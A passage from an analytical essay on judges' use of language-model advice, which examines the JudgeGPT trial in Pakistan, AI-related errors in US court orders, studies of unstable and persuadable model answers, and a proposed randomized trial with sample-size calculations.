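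The paper also estimates that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50. That figure assumes the same 38.5 extra cases a month, and that the government would respond by employing fewer judges. It excludes the labour costs of building and maintaining the tool. JudgeGPT cost only about $6 a month per active user to run, so even a small benefit might justify the expense, but the trial is weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

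### Were the decisions right?

Closing cases faster is only an improvement if the decisions don't get worse. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of harm in appeals or in the quality of written opinions, but neither measure shows whether a decision was correct.

At the median level of exposure, appeals fell by an estimated 0.2 or so per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19. The fall is only marginally significant, and it is not significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. The estimate also comes from the same comparison of districts as the case numbers, so it has the same problems.

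Even if the fall in the appeal rate is real, it could have happened without any decision getting better. If 1,000 cases lead to 19 appeals, and judges then close 63 more simple cases that nobody appeals, the rate falls to about 18 per 1,000. Whether losing parties appeal also depends on things other than error, such as whether they can afford it and whether they expect to win. Fluent, confident reasons for a wrong decision might discourage some of them from appealing.

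The outcomes of appeals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that it may take several years to observe a meaningful number of reversals. Reversals will also have a selection problem, much like the one in bail, because higher courts will never review most of the decisions. There are only about 19 appeals for every 1,000 closed cases.

To measure writing quality, the researchers collected opinions judges had submitted as part of the courses. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared each judge's opinions from before and after the course without being told which came first. It rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 per cent for the control group.

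The gap of 17 percentage points has a confidence interval from about zero to 34. Only 259 of the 1,559 judges are in this analysis, and they may have chosen which opinions to submit. There is also no obvious reason why a course on technology and law would make judges in the control group write worse. The gap may partly reflect chance or differences between the cases the judges were deciding.

To check GPT's grading, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 pairs of opinions. Leaving out ties, they agreed with GPT about which was better 70.6 per cent of the time, and with each other 73.0 per cent of the time. Where both lawyers preferred the same opinion, GPT agreed with them 75.9 per cent of the time. GPT can therefore stand in for a lawyer about as well as another lawyer can, although guessing would produce agreement half the time.

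GPT's grades could be biased between the groups even if they usually agree with lawyers' grades. If GPT gives slightly higher grades to prose that a related model helped write, its grades will favour the group that used JudgeGPT more. A text detector classified 15 per cent of the control group's later writing as AI-generated, and about 8.5 percentage points more of the trained judges' writing. It would be safer to have lawyers grade enough opinions from every group to compare the groups without GPT.

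Better grading would still not show whether the judges decided cases correctly. The lawyers and GPT compared opinions on their clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. But suppose two brothers dispute the ownership of a shop, and the judge believes the wrong one. JudgeGPT could help the judge set out the facts in order, cite the right statute and explain the conclusion well. The opinion would then get a higher grade even though it awarded the shop to the wrong brother. To find the mistake, a reviewer would need the evidence as well as the opinion.

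A less noticed and mildly worrying result is that judges with targeted training cited about 3 fewer statutes and precedents per opinion than the control group, which averaged 7.4. The drop isn't statistically significant on its own, but a joint test of the two groups with JudgeGPT suggests that access changed the number of citations (p = 0.037). Fewer citations might mean tighter opinions or thinner research, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

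### What judges asked for

The chat logs are the most valuable part of the trial because researchers rarely see what judges ask a model. A language model sorted the conversations by what the judge seemed to want. The percentages below are averages across 805 judges.

| What the judge wanted | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 55% | Find precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
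| Substantive delegation | 18% | Is this defendant in a smuggling case entitled to bail? |
| A task the judge had fully specified | 17% | Simplify this judgment for the litigants |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 4% | Critically analyse this draft |

Substantive delegation means giving the model the facts and asking it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance from the judge. In about 8 per cent of conversations, the judge asked for help choosing the ruling. One judge described a lawsuit between two brothers over their father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

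Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most of the conversations, but nearly one in five don't fit it, which is a lot for a tool meant only to assist. Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI in the courts in March 2025 on the condition that it supports human judges rather than replacing them, according to a policy brief by IPRI (2025), a research institute in Islamabad.

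The true extent of delegation could be higher than 18 per cent, because some requests for information may have settled a case. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. If the judge was handling such a suit, the answer could have decided whether it went ahead. The true extent could also be lower, because a judge who asks a model whether to grant bail may already have decided and only want a second opinion.

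The logs aren't enough to settle this, because the classifier processed only the judges' prompts. The paper doesn't report what JudgeGPT recommended in those cases, whether it was right or what the judge then decided, so *a*, *p* and *q* in the earlier identity are all unknown.

Compared with a generic course, targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving their own text and summarizing documents, and less for open legal questions. The targeted course had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. Judges who took it also seemed more likely to make decisions themselves and ask the model to carry them out. This is good evidence that a short course can steer judges towards safer uses.

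But a smaller share of risky requests doesn't mean fewer of them. Suppose a judge with generic training delegated something substantive in a fifth of their 25 prompts, and the targeted course cut that share in half. A judge who took the targeted course and sent 212 prompts would have delegated about 21 times, compared with 5 for the other judge. A court that wants judges to delegate less may therefore need to limit what the tool will answer, as well as teach judges how to use it.

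### Judges' use elsewhere

Judges in other countries are using language models without a trial of this kind. In a survey of US federal judges, 61.6 per cent of respondents said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The researchers asked 502 judges and 112 replied, so that percentage represents 69 judges. The true share among the 502 would be 14 per cent if none of the 390 who didn't reply used AI, and 91 per cent if all of them did. It is probably somewhere in the middle, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply.

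In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an order that contained serious errors, including misquotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said their chambers had issued the drafts before the usual review.

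Neither judge used the model. Its advice reached them as a colleague's draft, so a test of how well judges check a model's advice would have missed the problem. The errors were discovered because lawyers on the cases could compare the quotations with the originals.

England and Wales has gone further in making a model officially available. The Law Gazette reported in 2025 that judges there had a Microsoft language model on their computers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* guidance covers this tool, Copilot Chat, and applies to judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. Including staff is sensible given what happened in the two American cases. The Judicial Office also bought 300 licences for the fuller Copilot 365 for senior judges in July 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025).

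These are general office tools. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a government plan for tools closer to the work of judging. Crown Court judges would get AI assistants that analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial. A model that summarises the evidence can influence a verdict or sentence without recommending one, because the judge may never look at what the summary leaves out.

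The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, promises that AI will support judicial decisions without replacing them and will be subject to "robust testing". That promise would mean more if the testing included judges, because a developer could check thousands of summaries for accuracy and still not know whether judges who read them go back to the evidence when they should.

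India is testing a legal research assistant for judges and has built a second tool for dictating orders and judgments, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that judges in California are also testing an AI assistant, and that people in court won't know whether it is reviewing their case. This makes errors harder to find, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a model summarized the file has less reason to check the summary for omissions.

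### The missing trial

No published study seems to have recorded the decisions of working judges with and without a language model's advice and then checked which were right. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. If the sandbox also recorded each judge's decision before and after they saw a model's advice, it could begin to supply the missing data.

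Mock cases, like those in the reliance drills, would be the easiest place to start because experts could agree on the right answers in advance. The cases should be new. Posner and Saran warn that a model may have seen a published case and its outcome in training, which would make its advice look better than it would be in a live dispute. Researchers could give some judges the file alone and others the file with the model's advice.

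Judges who decide cases without AI are getting harder to find. More than half of the control group in Pakistan already used AI in their work every week, so a trial that withholds only one tool may be comparing two kinds of AI advice. Researchers who want to know how judges decide unaided will have to ask them not to use other AI tools either, and will probably need to do it soon, while most judges still remember how to work without them.

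## Do findings about risk scores hold for language model advice?

Some findings about risk scores probably hold for language model advice. Judges who get advice from a language model will still have their own aims, worry about blame and differ from one another, as judges with risk scores do. But a language model can write most of a judgment, while a risk score only gives the judge a number, so the language model's advice may well change more decisions. Researchers don't seem to have given the same judges both kinds of advice, so applying the risk-score findings to language models is a prediction.

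### How the two kinds of advice differ

| Risk score | Language model | Risk-score finding at stake | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same record, same score | Answer depends on the question and the material supplied | A test before adoption measures the accuracy of the advice judges will get | Less true |
| A later event shows whether the prediction was right | Lawyers may disagree about the right answer | Most judges do worse than the tool | Harder to show, and overrides are easier to defend |
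| A number or category | Reasons a judge can copy | Advice changes few decisions | More influence |
| One printout | Help with research, summaries and drafting | Judges openly override many recommendations | Fewer visible overrides, more hidden influence |

The finding that most judges do worse than the tool depends on having an outcome to check, such as whether a released defendant returns to court. Many legal questions have no such outcome. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers. They agreed closely where the marking rules settled the point. Where the rules did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models gave grades that matched or came close to the majority's. A model chosen for its agreement with such a panel would score well, and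 its advice would follow the majority reading. A judge who overrode that model might hold the minority view rather than be wrong.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar problem with Judge Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Asking for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer.

Studies of legal advice avoid the selective labels problem, because an expert can assess a ruling whichever way the judge decided. Judges may be better at spotting an invented precedent than a wrong risk score, because they can look up the citation.

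Written reasons could make advice much more influential. The Dane County commissioner could already look up much of what was on the printout, but a language model's memo might cite a precedent the judge has never read. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other side.

A chatbot's memo may also give a judge less protection from blame than an official recommendation does, and relying on one can embarrass the judge, as happened to the two federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted orders. Judges with risk scores sometimes cited a score that hadn't changed their decision, whereas judges with language models may use a memo's reasoning without mentioning the memo.

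Researchers can count how often judges override a printed risk score. But a judge who uses a model first for research, then to summarize and draft, may never see a recommendation to override. Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin, who proposed the court sandbox, describe an AI agent that searched a docket of 88,800 public comments on a federal environmental rule and wrote a memo with citations in 18 minutes. The memo looked comprehensive, but the agent had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge would have discovered this only by inspecting the agent's searches.

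### Accuracy depends on how the judge asks

Language models are less consistent than risk scores. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of the time each of 500 hard questions 20 times, in identical words. Each model gave contradictory answers to between 10.6 and 50.4 per cent of the questions. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a judge could not have told which answer to trust by reading carefully.

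A model's answer can also change when the question is reworded. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each question in nine ways. In only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute did the model give the same answer every time. These results overstate the problem for courts today, because most of the models were small or lightly trained and some of the wordings were double negatives that no judge would use. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But someone who wants a particular answer can still try different wordings until one produces it.

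The arguments a judge pastes into a model also affect its advice. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. Four models wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases. The researchers assigned the advocate models to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference.

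The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on which model judged. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. When the large commercial models judged, the average was 60 to 63 per cent. We would expect that average if about a fifth to a quarter of cases depended on who argued which side and the rest depended on the case itself.

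Judges are supposed to be open to persuasion, and these cases have no agreed answers, so the result doesn't show that the models decided badly. Suttle and Lillis also didn't test whether human judges are harder to sway. The practical concern is that a party with a better lawyer, or better AI, could influence the advice as well as the judge.

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, which is harder to excuse. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers repeated a case without arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time, so its 11 per cent is not evidence of an order effect. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97 per cent consistent and still changed its answer in 18 per cent of trials, about three times what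 chance would explain.

People have the same weakness. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave two models six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with those from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. Some participants and models gave a rating only at the end, while others also gave one halfway through the evidence. The figures below show how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

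| | One rating | Also rated halfway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.23 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.23 | +0.60 |
| People | +0.84 | +1.77 |

The order of the evidence affected the newer model less than it affected people, although telling the model to act as a legal expert or to reason carefully did not reliably remove the effect. The result for people may matter more to a court, because a model's summary that happens to put the incriminating evidence last could make a judge more inclined to convict, even if every sentence is accurate.

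A judge's own opinion can also sway the model, as the doctors' opinions seemed to do when they pasted in their own diagnoses. Schlegel warns fellow judges about this in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*. A standalone test could miss this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge is right in 750 of 1,000 cases. When the question is neutral, the model is right 84 per cent of the time, both in the cases the judge gets right and in those the judge gets wrong, so it contradicts 210 of the judge's 250 errors. If the judge mentions a tentative view, the model might be right in 96 per cent of the cases the judge gets right and 48 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 84 per cent, but it now contradicts only 120 of the 250 errors.

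A court should therefore ask how a model performs on neutral, leading and reordered versions of the same questions. It should also check which product the developer tested. According to Ho and Martin, federal judges are more likely to use the AI in legal research services than general-purpose models. In one test, a Westlaw tool found fewer than half as many federal crimes as Google's research agent and invented 121 provisions. A high score for a leading general model would be weak evidence of the quality of the advice those judges receive.

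### Why judges might react the same way

Better legal advice won't change a decision that is based on something other than the law. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran reused, the judges presumably knew that sympathy for the defendant was not a legal ground. A memo pointing this out might have made little difference, just as a low risk score makes little difference to a judge who is sentencing for retribution.

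Judges will probably also still fear blame, since voters who object to a release are unlikely to care whether the judge had a risk score or a language model's memo.

Judges also differ in their attitudes to AI before they see any advice. In the survey of 112 US federal judges, 22 per cent used AI weekly or daily, while about 20 per cent formally prohibited it in their chambers and 18 per cent discouraged it. A single average effect would hide these differences, as the average did for Kentucky's risk score.

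Judges will still have information that the model lacks, such as how a witness reacted to a question. But this gap is narrower than it was with risk scores. Some of the facts that the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to use were in written reports that the algorithm didn't use but a language model could read.

### Why the advice might have more influence

Judges may have disregarded scores because the scores added little to what they had just read in the file. If so, the low adherence is no reason to expect judges to disregard a memo that contains new information.

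A draft can also shape a decision before the judge has formed a view. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher that sells AI tools, cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which decisions were influenced by framing and by anchoring (the pull of whatever figure or position a person meets first). Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. A judge who reads a model's summary before deciding doesn't have that protection against anchoring.

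The finding that advice changes few decisions therefore seems the least likely to hold for language model advice. People's difficulty in telling good advice from bad seems more likely to persist, because explanations often make people accept right and wrong answers alike.

If both predictions are correct, standalone accuracy will matter more for language models than it did for risk scores. Suppose a judge is right 75 per cent of the time unaided and can't tell when the tool is right. The judge's final accuracy is then a weighted average of the judge's unaided accuracy and the tool's, and the weight on the tool is how often the judge adopts its answer when the two disagree.

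| Accuracy of the advice | Gives way in 19% of disagreements | Gives way in 60% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| 65% | 73.1% | 69.0% |

The 19 per cent is roughly the amount by which the printout reduced disagreement in Dane County, and the 60 per cent is taken from Anthropic's analysts. When the advice has more influence, the drop from 85 to 65 per cent lowers the judge's accuracy by 12 points instead of about 4. With a language model, a badly worded question could cause some of that drop.

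### Testing both kinds of advice in one trial

The Dane County design, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues randomized advice by case, is a good starting point. Each judge would decide a set of cases, and chance would determine what came with each file:

- no advice;
- the model's estimate of the probability that the claimant should win;
- the model's conclusion in one line;
- a memo with the same conclusion, plus reasons and citations.

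The probability stands in for a risk score, although it concerns a legal answer instead of a future event. All three kinds of advice would come from the same run of the model, so they would be equally accurate. Any difference in the judges' decisions would therefore come from the form of the advice. If the memo changed decisions no more than the probability did, the research on risk scores would become much more relevant to language models.

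About a fifth of the advice should be wrong, so that researchers can measure *p* and *q* separately. They could collect real errors by asking the model each question in many ways and keeping some of its wrong answers. They could then use *p* and *q* to estimate judges' accuracy at the model's normal error rate. For example, if judges were right 88 per cent of the time after right advice and 50 per cent after wrong advice, their accuracy would be 80.4 per cent in the trial and 84.2 per cent with a model that is wrong a tenth of the time. This assumes that judges would check the advice just as carefully when errors were rarer, which they might not.

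A panel of experts would decide the right answers beforehand and assess the rulings without knowing what advice each judge had seen. Judges should record the outcome on a form, separately from their reasons, because phrases copied from a memo would reveal which advice they had received. The experts won't always agree. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge, the graduates agreed on only 100.

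Cases that divide the panel should not count towards accuracy, but they could help measure how much the advice influences judges. Researchers could flip a coin to decide which side the advice supports, as in the Anthropic trial, and count how often judges end up on that side.

Judges should also record a provisional decision before seeing the advice, but only in a random half of cases. In the Polish study, giving an early rating roughly doubled the effect of evidence order on people's final ratings. Participants gave that early rating after reading only half the evidence, so the effect may be smaller for a judge who has read the whole file. Comparing the two groups of cases would show whether asking for a provisional decision changed the result.

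Planting errors in live cases would be unethical, because a litigant who never agreed to take part could lose as a result. The trial should use simulated cases, or closed ones with the names and details changed so that neither the model nor the judge recognizes them. The researchers should tell the judges in advance that some of the advice is wrong, and tell them afterwards which advice it was, so that no judge relies on a false precedent in a real case. Mehmood and colleagues obtained approval from two ethics bodies and informed consent from the judges who tested JudgeGPT, which would be a sensible minimum here.

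Nobody is jailed or released as a result of a simulated case, so the trial can't show how fear of blame affects judges' use of advice. A later trial could measure this effect in real cases by randomly showing or withholding unaltered memos. A later trial could also let judges question the model themselves, to measure how far the accuracy of the answers they get falls below the model's standalone score.

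### How many cases it would need

Suppose judges make errors in 30 per cent of cases without advice, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, which gives the two constants in the first bracket:

cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

This calculation treats every decision as independent. If each judge decided 50 cases in the same arm, and 2 per cent of the variation in errors came from differences between judges (an intra-judge correlation of 0.02), the researchers would have to multiply the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, which gives about 2,500 cases per arm. Randomizing by case removes much of this increase, but judges also differ in how they respond to advice, so 2,500 is still a prudent target.

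Four arms would then require 10,000 decisions, or 200 judges deciding 50 cases each. At half an hour per case, each judge would spend 25 hours on the trial, which is a lot to ask, though a judicial college could count it as training. More than 1,500 judges signed up for the JudgeGPT trial, which involved nine hours of lectures.

Even a trial of this size would miss a small benefit. If a memo changed only 56 decisions per 1,000, as the Dane County printout did, nearly all of those changes would have to correct errors to reduce the error rate by 5 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 30 to 29 per cent would take about 33,000 cases per arm, even if every decision were independent.

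The trial would be much better at measuring influence. In Dane County, the printout raised agreement with the tool from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 1,000 cases per arm, or 2,000 with the same allowance for differences between judges. The trial could therefore show whether memos influence judges more than scores do, even if it couldn't detect a small improvement in their decisions.

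It could also detect a fairly large difference in how well judges resist bad advice. With a fifth of the advice wrong, each of the three advised arms would contain 500 cases with wrong advice. If judges reached the right answer in 50 per cent of those cases after a one-line conclusion but 40 per cent after a persuasive memo, detecting the difference would take about 385 such cases per arm, or roughly 450 after allowing for differences between judges.
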